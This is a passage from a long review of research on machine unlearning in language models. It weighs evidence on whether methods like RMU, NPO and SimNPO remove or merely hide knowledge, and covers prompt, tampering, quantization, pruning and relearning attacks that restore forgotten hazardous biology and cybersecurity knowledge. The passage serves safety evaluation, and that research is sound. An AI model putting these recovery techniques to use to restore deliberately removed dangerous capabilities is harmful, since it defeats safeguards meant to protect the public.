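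The attack used the two-author version. A second language model, which had never seen TOFU, wrote prompts in eight styles for each of the 40 questions and revised those that failed. This produced 320 answers for each method. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1 for how much of the reference answer it revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a recovery.

| Model | Forget quality | Average recovery (%) | Range across the eight styles (%) |
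|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 72.8 | 47.5–87.5 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 74.7 | 50.0–85.0 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 75.3 | 45.0–90.0 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 84.3 | 70.0–95.0 |
| Base model | – | 87.5 | – |

Multiple-choice prompts recovered the least from all four models. A developer who tested only that format would have measured a recovery rate of 45 per cent for AltPO, half the rate for the best prompts.

Gupta and colleagues emphasise how close these rates are to the base model's 87.5 per cent. But they did not run the retain-only model through the same attack and judge, so we don't know what rate a model that had never learned the facts would get. Their main example is a SimNPO model that correctly gives the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti as Kuwait City. Another answer counted as a recovery was that he is male. A model that had never seen his biography might well guess both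 from his name.

The judge also accepts some wrong answers. Asked about the same author's parents, the SimNPO model wrote that his father was an architect and his mother a journalist. According to the biography, they were a florist and a game developer, but the judge scored the answer 0.739. One of the researchers checked ten answers without seeing the scores and agreed with the judge's verdict on seven. The paper also cites a correlation of 0.924 between the judge's scores and ROUGE-L, a measure of shared wording. This is limited evidence that the judge is accurate, because a wrong answer can share most of its wording with the reference answer. The one about the parents shares 11 of the reference's 14 words. Retrying makes it more likely that the judge will accept a wrong answer, because each attempt gives a plausible invention another chance to pass 0.2.

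How much this matters depends on the missing baseline. If $u$ is the recovery rate after unlearning and $b$ is the rate for the retain-only model, the share of the recoverable knowledge that unlearning put out of reach is

$$\frac{87.5 - u}{87.5 - b}.$$

For NPO, $u$ is 72.8. NPO would have blocked 17 per cent of the knowledge if $b$ were zero, 53 per cent if $b$ were 60, and all of it if $b$ were 72.8. A high $b$ is conceivable because the retain-only model "leaked" on 62 per cent of TOFU questions within 128 samples in the leak@k tests, although those tests used a different scoring method.

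Some recoveries were more than guesses, however. One NPO model reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how an author's parents' professions had shaped his style, and an AltPO model reproduced a sentence about an author's themes, also word for word. These cases show that a model can have a forget quality above 0.9 and still output forgotten facts when someone uses only prompts. The evidence is weakest for RMU, which has the highest rate in the table. Of its three answers in the ten-answer check, two wrongly described a novelist as a writer of programming books, and the third mostly elaborated on what the question had already revealed.

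The results may also understate the danger for real data. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) suggests that unlearning may look more robust on facts researchers added by fine-tuning, as in TOFU, than on facts from the original training.

### Low leakage in other languages

Gupta and colleagues also translated the 40 questions into German, French, Spanish, Hindi, Chinese, Arabic and Japanese and asked them without an attack. Of 1,116 answers, 33 (about 3 per cent) overlapped enough with the reference to count as leaks. Unlearning in English may carry over to other languages, or the model, which learned the biographies in English, may never have been able to recall them in a language such as Hindi. The researchers did not check this by putting the translated questions to the base model.

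The pattern of leaks supports that explanation. For all four methods, the leak rate was 10 per cent in German and zero in Arabic, Hindi and Japanese, so the language mattered far more than the unlearning method. The measure may also contribute, because it counts shared words, and a correct answer in Arabic script would share none with an English reference. The researchers do not say whether they translated the references.

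In the tests by Doshi and Stickland, by contrast, translation into Hindi was the most effective variation for Llama after LLMU was used to unlearn biology. Llama's training data could have covered biology in many languages, whereas TOFU's fictitious authors existed only in an English dataset. The 3 per cent is therefore poor evidence that a model is safe when users ask about real hazards in another language.

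### Where prompting fails

Other experiments recovered much less. *REBEL* (Rybak, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) introduced the attack that the Amherst team adapted. In its tests, which used a different judge and 20 TOFU authors, the attack recovered 60 per cent of the answers from a SimNPO model but only 8.25 per cent from one treated with GradDiff, which combines gradient ascent with training on the retain set. *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) reports a leakage rate of 11.6 per cent for its own method under four fixed jailbreak prompts, compared with 42.8 per cent for a version of gradient ascent. *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) describes a method that intervenes while the model is running, and 64 samples per question recovered 0.25 per cent of the answers from one model and none from another. In the last two papers, the researchers chose the attacks on their own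 methods, and neither attack adapted to the model's replies.

*Stress Testing Unlearning Algorithms* (Diamant, Glazer and Fetaya, 2027; online August 2026) compared prompt attacks that use the model's weights with attacks that don't, on the same models. Its benchmark, WMDP++, supplements the WMDP questions with attacks and with 100 safe questions per field on closely related topics. The researchers tested RMU, NPO, SimNPO, ELM (which steers the model away from what an expert would write) and OrthoGrad (which adjusts the forgetting steps so that they interfere less with the retain set). Two black-box attacks used a second model to write prompts. The white-box attack was an improved version of the string search that Li and colleagues had used. The researchers dropped another attack because its prompts kept hinting at the answers. The table shows percentage accuracy on the biology questions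 and includes only the better of the two black-box attacks.

| Method | Llama: no attack | Llama: black-box | Llama: white-box | Zephyr: no attack | Zephyr: black-box | Zephyr: white-box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 69.1 | – | – | 65.9 | – | – |
| RMU | 25.0 | 25.7 | 28.1 | 31.7 | 30.9 | 36.4 |
| ELM | 33.2 | 25.9 | 49.1 | 26.6 | 54.1 | 49.3 |
| NPO | 29.5 | 25.3 | 54.2 | 25.3 | 27.2 | 51.7 |
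| SimNPO | 26.1 | 24.7 | 60.1 | 45.6 | 33.5 | 41.4 |
| OrthoGrad | 27.4 | 24.7 | 62.5 | 30.7 | 29.6 | 47.4 |

On Llama, the black-box attacks recovered almost nothing, while the white-box attack brought the OrthoGrad and SimNPO models most of the way back to the base model's score. Diamant and colleagues infer that models are relatively safe when the attacker lacks full access. ELM on Zephyr-7B is an exception, since a black-box attack doubled its score and raised it more than the white-box attack did. Cybersecurity scores followed the same general pattern, but with smaller gains.

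Long prompts probably made several of the unlearned models collapse, which gives reason to doubt that the black-box attacks failed because the knowledge was well protected. When the researchers placed solved questions before each safe biology question, RMU, NPO, SimNPO and OrthoGrad all scored exactly 25 per cent on both models. A model guessing at random on 100 questions gets exactly 25 right only about one time in eleven, so eight such scores almost certainly mean that the models were choosing the same letter every time. SimNPO on Llama also scored 24.67 per cent under both black-box attacks.

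RMU resisted attack best here, whereas Gupta and colleagues found it the easiest to attack. Part of its resistance on Llama came from general damage to the model, whose MMLU score fell from 60.1 to 40.2 and whose score on the safe biology questions fell from 100 to 26. On Zephyr-7B, where RMU lowered the MMLU score by about one point, the white-box attack got 36.4 per cent. Even there, RMU cut the score on the safe questions from 98 to 47.

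### White-box tests of a hosted model

Even if users can only send prompts, testing with prompts isn't sufficient, because attackers will keep inventing new ones after the test. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that there are vastly more strings of 20 tokens than particles in the known universe. They borrow the engineering principle of testing a building under loads well above those it will carry, and apply it to language models by tampering with them, which means changing their weights or internal activations.

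Let $h$ be the best score that known prompts can extract, $H$ the best that any prompt could extract, and $T$ the score after tampering. Testing with prompts yields $h$, which can only be lower than $H$ or equal to it, whereas a safety claim needs a ceiling on $H$. If tampering always recovers at least as much as prompting, then

$$h \le H \le T,$$

and $T$ is such a ceiling. Nobody can measure $H$, so Che and colleagues checked whether $h \le T$ held for prompt attacks that they treated as stand-ins for future ones.

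The study tested 65 models: one public model and 64 made by applying eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and saving each at eight stages. It ran five prompt attacks and six kinds of tampering on every model and measured accuracy on the WMDP biology questions. Each attack had to work across all questions, so it couldn't simply force one particular answer. The fine-tuning attacks used at most 128 examples and 16 training steps.

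The better of two fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models. The UK AI Security Institute then supplied a private attack that the researchers outside the institute had not seen, and fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65. On the original Llama, the best prompt attack also outperformed the best tampering attack, reaching 75 per cent against 71. The relation $H \le T$ is therefore an empirical pattern, and an evaluator who relies on it should expect exceptions.

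Milder tampering helped predict how well prompting would work. Deleting some of the weights, or fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text, raised scores most on the models that were also most vulnerable to prompts. This correlation was weaker for the institute's attack but still present. When Che and colleagues used four attack results to predict a model's worst score under prompting, including tampering among the four raised the correlation between predicted and actual scores from 0.77 to 0.83. The gain is useful but modest, and all the models descend from the same Llama model.

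White-box tests also miss some attacks. *Red teaming LLM unlearning* examines LUNAR, a method that had looked robust even against white-box attacks, and presents two new ways to recover the unlearned knowledge. $T$ is likewise only the best result among the tampering attacks tried so far.

### The objection from private weights

The score after tampering can be a correct upper bound on what prompts can recover and still be too high to help with a decision. Representation rerouting, the method with the best balance of forgetting and general ability in the tests by Che and colleagues, had a score of 26 per cent. Prompt attacks raised it to 28 and tampering to 66. For ELM, the corresponding figures were 24, 38 and 71. A provider that keeps the weights private could fairly say that prompts recovered almost nothing from the first model, and that its customers can't carry out the attack that reached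 66 per cent. Tampering brought seven of the eight methods to between 57 and 71 per cent, so the upper bound hardly distinguishes a model that resists prompts from one that doesn't. The eighth, TAR, stayed at 36, but its model often had difficulty producing fluent text.

After other researchers showed how easily RMU could be undone, a co-author of the WMDP paper, which introduced RMU, raised a related objection about fine-tuning access. The co-author replied that the work had mainly assumed a provider who offers fine-tuning as a service and applies unlearning last, and that an attack that fine-tunes an already unlearned model reverses that order.

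This is a fair reply to anyone who says such attacks refute the paper's original claim. But the provider has to repeat the unlearning for every customer's model and check that it worked each time. This may not take long, since Doshi and Stickland needed about 20 minutes on one processor to apply RMU to models of this size. The WMDP paper's evidence for this arrangement consisted of probes and the automated jailbreak, as the co-author acknowledged. Li and colleagues did not test whether RMU works as well on a model that a hostile customer has just trained. The defence also stops working if someone steals the weights.

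The same co-author welcomed the wider attacks and was unsure whether RMU should still count as unlearning or as a robust form of refusal. The co-author thought "circuit breaking", a name later researchers gave to an extension of RMU, was a better description. The critics replied that they saw refusal as a filter in front of an intact capability, and both unlearning and circuit breaking as interference with the capability itself. A provider whose customers can only send prompts may accept either a filter or interference if it withstands their prompts, but anyone who publishes the weights has to know whether the capability remains and could be restored.

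## Hidden knowledge and removed knowledge

Knowledge that an unlearned model no longer shows may be hidden, meaning the weights still encode it, or removed, meaning nobody can recover it from the weights. A wrong answer is consistent with both, so researchers have begun to examine what happens inside the model between the question and the answer.

### Three explanations of a failed answer

Each layer of a language model adds something to the activations it receives, so they form a running total. Much of what a layer adds comes from its neurons. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, a study from the Anthropic Fellows Program, describe a neuron as adding one fixed list of numbers, multiplied by how strongly the neuron fires. Let $h$ be the running total when the model reads text $x$, $a_i(x)$ the strength with which neuron $i$ fires, and $w_i$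 its fixed list. The neurons in a layer then change the total to

$$h' = h + \sum_i a_i(x)\, w_i .$$

The total after the last layer determines how probable each next word is. Because $w_i$ is fixed, researchers can work out which words a neuron makes more likely. They can also use the running total partway through the model to estimate which answer is most probable at that point.

An unlearned model that can't say which organ makes insulin may have lost the fact, so that no combination of neurons favours "pancreas" any more. In the companion paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) imitated such a loss by switching neurons off. When they switched off the neurons that helped a model recall who wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, it named Jorge Luis Borges instead of Gabriel García Márquez, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活*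 (2026), a Chinese news report on both papers. A model that has lost a single fact may therefore give a fluent, plausible guess based on what it still knows.

The model may also still have the fact but be unable to retrieve it, because medical text triggers so much noise that the later layers can't function. Or it may compute "pancreas" in the middle layers and then suppress it just before the output. Each explanation would produce different measurements.

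| Measurement | Knowledge gone | Computation disrupted | Answer suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer favoured in the middle layers | A plausible guess | None, or an arbitrary one | The right one |
| Unusual neuron activity | None needed | Strong on the targeted text, weak elsewhere | Strong near the output |
| Effect of cancelling the unusual activity | None | The right answer returns | The right answer returns |

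A lost fact and a disrupted computation look the same in the middle layers, because the right answer doesn't appear in either case. To tell them apart, researchers have to cancel the disruption and see whether the answer comes back. One model may also show all three patterns, since a method could erase some facts and only suppress others.

### The study of 23 unlearned models

In a study dated 23 November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested 23 public unlearned models on the 1,987 WMDP cybersecurity questions. On most of the questions that the base model had got right, 14 of the 23 still ranked the right answer text first. Some of the models scored close to 25 per cent when they had to choose a letter. Shone and Dunlap conclude that most of the methods "appear to hide hazardous knowledge rather than remove it".

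If all four texts sounded equally likely, a model that knew nothing about cybersecurity would rank the right one first about a quarter of the time, so "most" is well above chance. The real baseline is probably higher, because the comparison includes only questions that the base model got right, and it may have got some of them right because the correct option sounded more natural. An unlearned model could do the same without knowing anything about cyberattacks. A retain-only model would show how often this happens, but WMDP doesn't have one.

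The methods with the lowest scores on the standard test worked like a backdoor, a hidden switch that a certain kind of input turns on. Infobae reports that after unlearning, some neurons fired 20 to 100 times more strongly on cybersecurity text but stayed weak on other text. For these neurons, $a_i(x)$ becomes so large that their contributions far outweigh the rest of the sum. RMU's loss rewards a very similar response, a large and meaningless activation on hazardous text.

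Gradient ascent, NPO, SimNPO and TAR produced the other pattern, in which models seemed to compute the answer in the middle layers and suppress it in the later ones. The neurons involved had been active on all kinds of text before unlearning, and 凤凰网 reports that the training made them 3 to 50 times more active, or hundreds of times with TAR. Because these neurons aren't specific to cybersecurity, unlearning also damaged the models' handling of unrelated text. This may be why NPO did so much harm to instruction-following and mathematics when Fan and colleagues compared twelve methods.

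In several of the models, Shone and Dunlap reset a few dozen of about 460,000 neurons to their state before unlearning. Some of the suppressed right answers then ranked first again, whereas resetting randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect. Resetting a neuron copies part of the base model back in, but the copied neurons are unlikely to have held the answers themselves. In the companion paper, removing a single fact meant changing between 44 and 273 neurons for 15 of the 18 facts tested, so a few dozen neurons could hardly hold many facts on their own.

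Another experiment avoids most of this objection. On cybersecurity questions, unlearning had shifted the running total in one overall direction. The usual way to remove a direction $d$ (scaled to length 1) is to subtract the part of the total that lies along it:

$$h' = h - (h \cdot d)\, d .$$

The researchers removed the shift from models treated with two methods, K-FADE and CUT (also the name of RMU's forerunner). The models then ranked the right answer first on 72 to 84 per cent of questions, up from 32 to 47 per cent. The shift's direction was the same for every question, so removing it couldn't have supplied the right answers to hundreds of different four-choice questions. That information must have come from the unlearned models' own weights.

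This result also makes it doubtful that the other nine models had lost their knowledge. A model that ranks the right answer first on 32 to 47 per cent of questions does not do so on "most" of them. If both measurements used the same questions, the K-FADE and CUT models were among the nine, yet they kept a great deal of their knowledge.

### Limits of the study

Shone and Dunlap worked with public models, not Anthropic's commercial systems. A model with 460,000 neurons is small by the standards of 2026, and larger models might store or hide knowledge differently. The results also concern particular unlearning methods, so, as Inc. Russia points out, they don't prove that complete removal is impossible.

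The study also didn't measure whether any of these models could help someone carry out a cyberattack. The right text ranks first whenever it is more likely than the other three, even if its probability is only one in a million. In that case, someone who typed in the question would almost never see it. Resetting neurons also requires a copy of the base model, and an attacker who has one doesn't need the unlearned model. The experiment is therefore better evidence about where the knowledge is than about what an attacker could do.

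Infobae also reports that the researchers suspect a method that really removed dangerous information might do badly on today's benchmarks. Hazardous facts share parts of the model with harmless ones. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct makes the word "John" more likely both when a question is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and when it is about the author of the fourth Gospel. Weakening that neuron to remove the first fact could damage the second, which would lower the method's score on a test of general knowledge. A backdoor leaves the neuron alone and interferes only when the text is about cybersecurity, so it passes. If the suspicion is right, developers who choose methods by their benchmark scores will tend to choose those that hide knowledge. Shone and Dunlap doubt that a trained model can completely forget cybersecurity knowledge missing from the forget set, and suggest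 separating such knowledge during training, which Anthropic has tried.

### Recovery through compression

Resetting neurons takes a researcher who is looking for hidden knowledge, but compressing a model can bring the knowledge back unintentionally. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) tested four-bit quantization on Llama-2-7B with the news benchmark MUSE. Four-bit quantization compresses a model by moving every weight to the nearest of 16 values.

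This rounding can undo unlearning because unlearning changes most weights very little. Suppose the 16 values are 0.01 apart and unlearning has moved each weight by 0.0001. About one weight in 100 will then round to a different value than it would in the base model, and the other 99 will round to the same value. Eight bits allow 256 values, about 17 times closer together, so about one weight in six will round differently and more of the unlearning will survive.

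In 2026 a participant in a short course on AI safety repeated the experiment on TOFU with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and added pruning, which saves memory by setting the smallest weights to zero. The table shows the average probability the model gave to the right answers about the authors it was supposed to forget. Before compression, this average was 0.992 for the base model and 0.104 for the retain-only model.

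| Method | Uncompressed | 8-bit | 4-bit | 10% pruned | 20% pruned | 30% pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GradDiff | 0.028 | 0.033 | 0.672 | 0.187 | 0.979 | 0.938 |
| SimNPO | 0.088 | 0.096 | 0.210 | 0.112 | 0.333 | 0.935 |
| RMU | 0.067 | 0.083 | 0.649 | 0.124 | 0.963 | 0.940 |

Before compression, all three models appear to have unlearned successfully, since they give the right answers a lower probability than the retain-only model does. After 30 per cent pruning, all three are close to the base model. Neither form of compression used any training data, so neither could have added facts about invented authors, and a probability above 0.9 is far too high for guesswork. The weights must therefore still have contained the biographies after unlearning.

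SimNPO held up best under four-bit storage. It had changed the weights about twice as much as GradDiff and three to four times as much as RMU, which fits the explanation that rounding erases small changes. But RMU changed the weights least, and its model still recovered slightly less of the removed knowledge than GradDiff's, so the size of the changes can't be the whole explanation. For pruning, it matters which weights a method changes. In one type of layer component, 76 per cent of the weights that GradDiff had changed most were among the smallest tenth, and pruning deletes the smallest weights first.

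Unlearning with GradDiff lowered a combined score for general usefulness to 0.465, compared with 0.648 for the retain-only model. Pruning a fifth of the weights raised the score to 0.637. A developer who checked only this score would think that pruning had repaired the model, although it had also restored nearly all of the biographies.

The replication is a beginner's project, and its write-up lists 450 authors for TOFU, which has 200, so the exact figures need confirmation. But the four-bit result agrees with the 2024 paper, which used another benchmark and an older model. Testing the compressed version doesn't take much compute, so a developer who publishes weights has little excuse for skipping the test.

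### When a probe finds nothing

Researchers can also look for knowledge directly by training probes on a model's activations, as Li and colleagues did with their unlearned model. Probes can be very precise. Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues used single-neuron probes to find neurons closely tied to particular features of the input. If a model still holds a fact, it seems reasonable to expect a probe to find it.

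The original RMU experiments show how a probe can miss knowledge that a model still has. Li and colleagues' probes did little better than chance, but RMU had changed only three of Zephyr-7B's 32 layers, so any knowledge stored in the other 29 was still there. A probe reads the activations that a piece of text produces, and RMU had filled those with noise. The probes' low accuracy therefore shows only that the noise hid the answers at the probed layers, and doesn't reveal what the untouched weights contained.

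Two tests on the same model can also support opposite conclusions about whether unlearning removed its knowledge. Another small project studied six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. One of them, treated with a variant of RMU called ILU-RMU, scored 34.3 per cent on the WMDP biology questions, compared with 73.2 for the base model. The project first tested whether this version was merely refusing to answer, by removing the direction in its activations that governs refusal. Its refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 98 per cent to zero, but its biology score did not recover. The project then removed the direction in which unlearning had shifted the activations on biology text, and the score rose to 57.9. Removing other directions for comparison had no significant effect.

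When a probe finds no trace of the removed knowledge, the result counts for more if the same probe finds that knowledge in the base model. Otherwise the probe may be too weak. Even then, the result covers only the parts of the model and the kinds of encoding that the probe can read. *Don't Forget Your Embeddings* (Suslik, Shafran and Geva, 2026) suggests that forgotten knowledge remains recoverable partly because unlearning methods overlook the embedding layer, the table that turns each token into numbers before the first layer. If so, researchers who examine only the later layers may miss some of what remains.

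### When a probe finds something

A positive result is also ambiguous. Researchers train a probe on the right answers, so it may learn the subject from them instead of finding it in the model. Running the same probe on a retain-only model would show how much it can learn this way. This comparison is possible with TOFU but not with WMDP.

A model may also contain information that it never uses. David Bau, an interpretability researcher at Northeastern University, told Mounk in *David Bau on How—and Whether—Artificial Intelligence Thinks* that much of his field comes down to finding out what information a network contains and what information it uses. A probe tests only whether the information is there. To find out whether the model uses it, researchers have to change the information inside the model and see whether the output changes, as Shone and Dunlap did when they reset neurons.

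Even a change in the output can mean less than it seems to. In the project on six Llama models, removing the shifted direction raised the RMU model's biology score from 28.0 to 53.9 per cent, more than half of the way back to the base model's score. In a small sample of cases where the model's answer had changed, its reasoning supported the right answer 40 per cent of the time. In 23 per cent of cases it chose the right option but wrote nothing that supported it, and in 37 per cent it contradicted itself or was incoherent. It was also contradictory or incoherent in 37 per cent of cases where it had answered correctly both before and after the change, compared with about 7 per cent for the base model. Much of the incoherence therefore came from the damage that unlearning had done, and didn't show that the recovered answers were lucky guesses.

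The same procedure recovered 64 per cent of the NPO model's lost accuracy on biology, but the model wrote incoherent text whatever the question. As it stood, it would have been useless to someone who wanted instructions. An attacker with the weights could still try to repair its writing with more training, which might also restore its knowledge of biology.

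## Relearning as a test of removal

More training can bring back what an unlearned model seemed to have lost. Researchers call this relearning, and they study it both as a threat and as a measurement. Those studying the threat want to know how hard it would be for an attacker to make released weights dangerous again. If training on virology papers restores the ability, it makes no difference to them whether the training uncovered old knowledge or taught it afresh. The difference matters when relearning is used as a measurement, because the aim is to find out whether the knowledge was in the weights all along. Li and colleagues trained an unlearned model on the cybersecurity forget set, and its score came back. This demonstrated the threat but did not show that the knowledge had survived RMU, because the forget set itself teaches cybersecurity.

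A model should recover hidden knowledge faster than it could learn the same material from nothing. Testing this requires a retain-only model to train in the same way, and WMDP doesn't have one. Deeb and Roger point out that without this baseline, the number of training steps can't show whether information was hidden or removed. Some methods also just make fine-tuning slower. Deeb and Roger therefore designed a test that doesn't depend on speed.

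### Training on some facts and testing on others

Their definition of removal starts from a single fact. The World Health Organization was founded in 1948. Had it been 1949, the base model's weights would be slightly different. Unlearning has removed the fact if nobody could tell from the unlearned weights which year was the right one. If $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ the base model's weights and $U(\theta)$ the weights after unlearning, this means

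$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0,$$

where $I$ is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. Nobody can calculate it for a real language model, so the test estimates it in four steps:

1. Choose facts that the model knows and that don't help anyone guess one another, such as the year Juan Carlos I became King of Spain and the year Pac-Man came out.
2. Unlearn all of them.
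3. Retrain the unlearned model on a randomly chosen part of them, $T$.
4. Ask it about the rest, $V$.

If unlearning only taught the model to withhold this kind of fact, retraining on $T$ should undo the withholding and restore the answers in $V$ too, but it can't restore them if the facts are gone.

The argument depends on the facts being independent. After retraining, the right answers can come only from the unlearned weights or from $T$, and independence rules out $T$. WMDP in its original form doesn't meet this condition. For example, it has two questions about what a certain program in the 2014 Jeep Cherokee is for, and training on one would teach the answer to the other. Deeb and Roger removed near-duplicates and questions that test a skill, which left 785 of the 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions. They also made a dataset of invented people with random birth years, where they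 could check independence directly. A model that had never seen any of the birthdays scored at most 31.2 per cent on $V$ after retraining. Guessing gives 25 per cent, and picking the best of many runs probably accounts for some of the difference.

A mistake in this dataset shows how sensitive the test is to errors in the data. In an early version, a few names appeared more than once with different birth years, and retraining recovered the birthdays. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger corrected the names, and retraining then failed to recover most of the information for two of the three unlearning methods.

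### How much knowledge came back

The main experiments used Llama 3 8B and three unlearning methods: GradDiff, RMU and training on all the wrong answers to each question. Besides the birthdays, they used three sets of facts that the model had learned in its original training: the years of twentieth-century events, questions from MMLU split by subject, and the reduced WMDP. Each set had five groups of 157 facts, four for retraining and one for testing. Deeb and Roger unlearned the facts as plain sentences but retrained and tested with multiple-choice questions. They ran six passes over the data at each of six learning rates (which set how much training adjusts the weights) and kept the best score.

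For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was above 88 per cent with every method when unlearning had lowered accuracy on the retain set by no more than 5 per cent. On the historical years, most of the forgotten facts were still recoverable even after stronger unlearning with an RMU setting that lowered retain accuracy to 25 per cent.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on $V$ after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on $V$ after the same retraining. This ratio gives credit for guessing. Suppose the original model scores 70 per cent and the unlearned one 62, so that the rate is 89 per cent. A model that knew nothing would score 25 and still have a rate of 36 per cent. Subtracting the 25 points from both scores gives the share of knowledge that came back:

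$$\frac{62 - 25}{70 - 25} = \frac{37}{45} \approx 82\%.$$

The correction matters more when the original model's score is lower. With scores of 40 and 35.4, the rate is again 89 per cent, but the corrected share is only 69. Deeb and Roger put sampling error at up to 5.5 points per score, so the 82 per cent in the example could be anything from 70 to 94 even if the original model's score were exact. The published 88 per cent overstates the share of knowledge recovered, but not by enough to change the conclusion that most of it was still there.

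The birthdays, which the model had learned by fine-tuning, gave a different result. RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35 per cent. If the original model knew nearly all the birthdays, guessing alone would produce a rate of about 25 per cent, so relearning recovered very little after those two methods. Deeb and Roger could confirm independence only on this dataset, using a model that had never learned the facts. For the other three, they relied on how they had chosen the questions, though learning when Pac-Man came out seems unlikely to teach a model the dates of other events.

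### When retraining recovers nothing

A relearning test might find nothing because it is too weak, so Deeb and Roger tried theirs on a model known to contain hidden facts. They taught it birthdays by changing only the first half of its layers, until it got 98 per cent right. Then they unlearned some of the birthdays by changing only the second half, so the first half still held the facts. Accuracy on the unlearned birthdays fell to 35 per cent, and retraining on some of them raised accuracy on the rest to 83 per cent. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, but Deeb and Roger concede that it could miss them if a method hid each fact in a different part of the model.

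The test also needs facts that don't help a model learn one another, and the ability to write computer code is hard to divide that way. In *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, a post about the paper, Roger argues that most skills also rest on information that developers could remove, such as the syntax of a programming language. A reader objected that cutting everything about Harry Potter out of a model might leave a hole of exactly the right shape, which a little related training could fill quickly. Roger replied that an attacker could fill the hole too, so the removal would offer little protection. This reply addresses the risk from attackers but not whether relearning shows that information remained. With random birth years it does, because the hole could help recover a year only if its shape depended on that year, and then the weights would still contain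 the information.

### Recovery from five or ten examples

Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024) used far less training data in *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*. They retrained versions of Zephyr-7B that had undergone RMU, NPO or direct preference optimization (DPO), which they included as an example of ordinary refusal training. The base model answered 64.4 per cent of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

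| WMDP biology accuracy (%) | RMU | NPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 29.9 | 29.5 | 27.9 |
| After 5 forget-set examples | 62.4 | 47.4 | 57.3 |
| After 10 retain-set examples | 61.6 | 52.7 | 57.0 |

Retraining on five examples restored almost all of the RMU model's lost accuracy. The examples came from the forget set, so they were related to the questions, but they could not have taught the model the answers. Accuracy rose by 32.5 points, or about 414 more correct answers out of 1,273, far more than five examples could contain. Łucki and colleagues also recovered 64.7 per cent accuracy from the RMU model without retraining, by removing certain directions from its activations. RMU had evidently left most of the knowledge in place.

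Łucki and colleagues call the ten examples in the last row unrelated because they came from the retain set, which by definition doesn't overlap with the knowledge being tested. With 1,000 such examples, all three models recovered fully. But a retain set can include general biology, so "unrelated" examples may still come from the same broad field. Doshi and Stickland restored an RMU model's knowledge with ordinary web text. In contrast, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) found that a few forget-set or related examples fully restored knowledge after methods similar to RMU, but irrelevant ones did not. Developers need to know which account is right, because a customer who fine-tunes a model on harmless data might unintentionally undo its unlearning.

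### Benign relearning

In *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025) studied this kind of accident, though they describe it as an attack. They call it benign relearning. Their attacker has the unlearned model's weights or can fine-tune the model through an interface, but has neither the base model nor the whole forget set. The training data may cover the same subject as the test questions but must not contain the answers.

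Researchers tested relearning on WMDP by picking 15 questions that the unlearned model could no longer answer and having GPT write paragraphs of general background from public articles on the same subjects. After training on these paragraphs, the model answered 70 WMDP questions in its own words, and a judge model scored the answers from 1 to 10. The original Zephyr-7B averaged 5.92. Unlearning with gradient ascent reduced this to 1.27, and training on the paragraphs raised it to 6.2. For NPO, another unlearning method, the same training raised the score from 1.29 to 4.97.

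These scores are weaker evidence than they appear because the judge rated how relevant an answer was, not whether its details were correct. A model that had only stopped writing gibberish would also score better. The retrained model scored higher than the original, which suggests that the new text also contributed to its score.

An experiment with *Harry Potter and the Order of the Phoenix* gives much stronger evidence that unlearning can leave memorised text in a model. Hu and colleagues made a Llama model memorise an excerpt, had it unlearn the excerpt, and then trained it on general facts about Harry, Ron and Hermione that contained no text from the excerpt. They gave the model the first half of each of fifteen 80-word passages and measured how closely its continuation matched the book, where 1 is a perfect match. The model scored 0.84 after memorising the excerpt, 0.03 after unlearning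 with NPO, and 0.72 after training on the facts. A model can't learn the next 40 words of a novel from facts about its characters, so the unlearned model must still have had the text.

To see why this happens, Hu and colleagues trained a model on lists of common first names in which the pair "Anthony Mark" kept recurring. They unlearned the lists until the model never produced the pair, then retrained it on the same lists cut off at "Anthony", so "Mark" never appeared in the new data. After 17 steps, the model wrote "Mark" after "Anthony" every time if the pair had originally appeared seven times in each list, 23 per cent of the time if it had appeared three times, and never if it had appeared once. Unlearning had made both names improbable but had not removed the model's association between them.

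Hu and colleagues also varied the text used for retraining. Japanese text ending in "Anthony" brought the pair back 9 per cent of the time, no more than gibberish did. English women's names brought it back 20 per cent of the time, although they included neither Anthony nor Mark. Hu and colleagues attribute the difference to how closely the text is related to the forget set. But lists of women's names also look much like lists of men's names, so the cause could be the form of the text instead of its subject.

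### Similar sentences matter more than a similar topic

Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, separated the effect of a retraining text's form from the effect of its subject. They began with BLUR, a benchmark that had sorted retraining texts into three sets, highly, moderately and barely relevant to the forgotten material. In BLUR's results, more relevant texts recovered more of that material. However, the sets differed in size and BLUR measured recovery after one pass through each, so a model trained on a larger set had taken more steps. Recovery also rose and fell during training, so a single measurement could miss the peak. When Yoon and colleagues gave every set the same number of steps and took the highest score along the way, most of the advantage of relevant texts disappeared. On the Harry Potter questions, "Lorem ipsum" filler text recovered about as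 much as descriptions of Harry.

They then used TOFU to set topic against form. The forgotten facts were the full names of authors, which the model had to give in answer to questions such as who was born in Kuwait City on a certain date. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors. The other asked for full names in the same wording, but of authors from the retain set. Yoon and colleagues measured how similar two strings are by counting the fewest single-character changes $d$ that turn one into the other:

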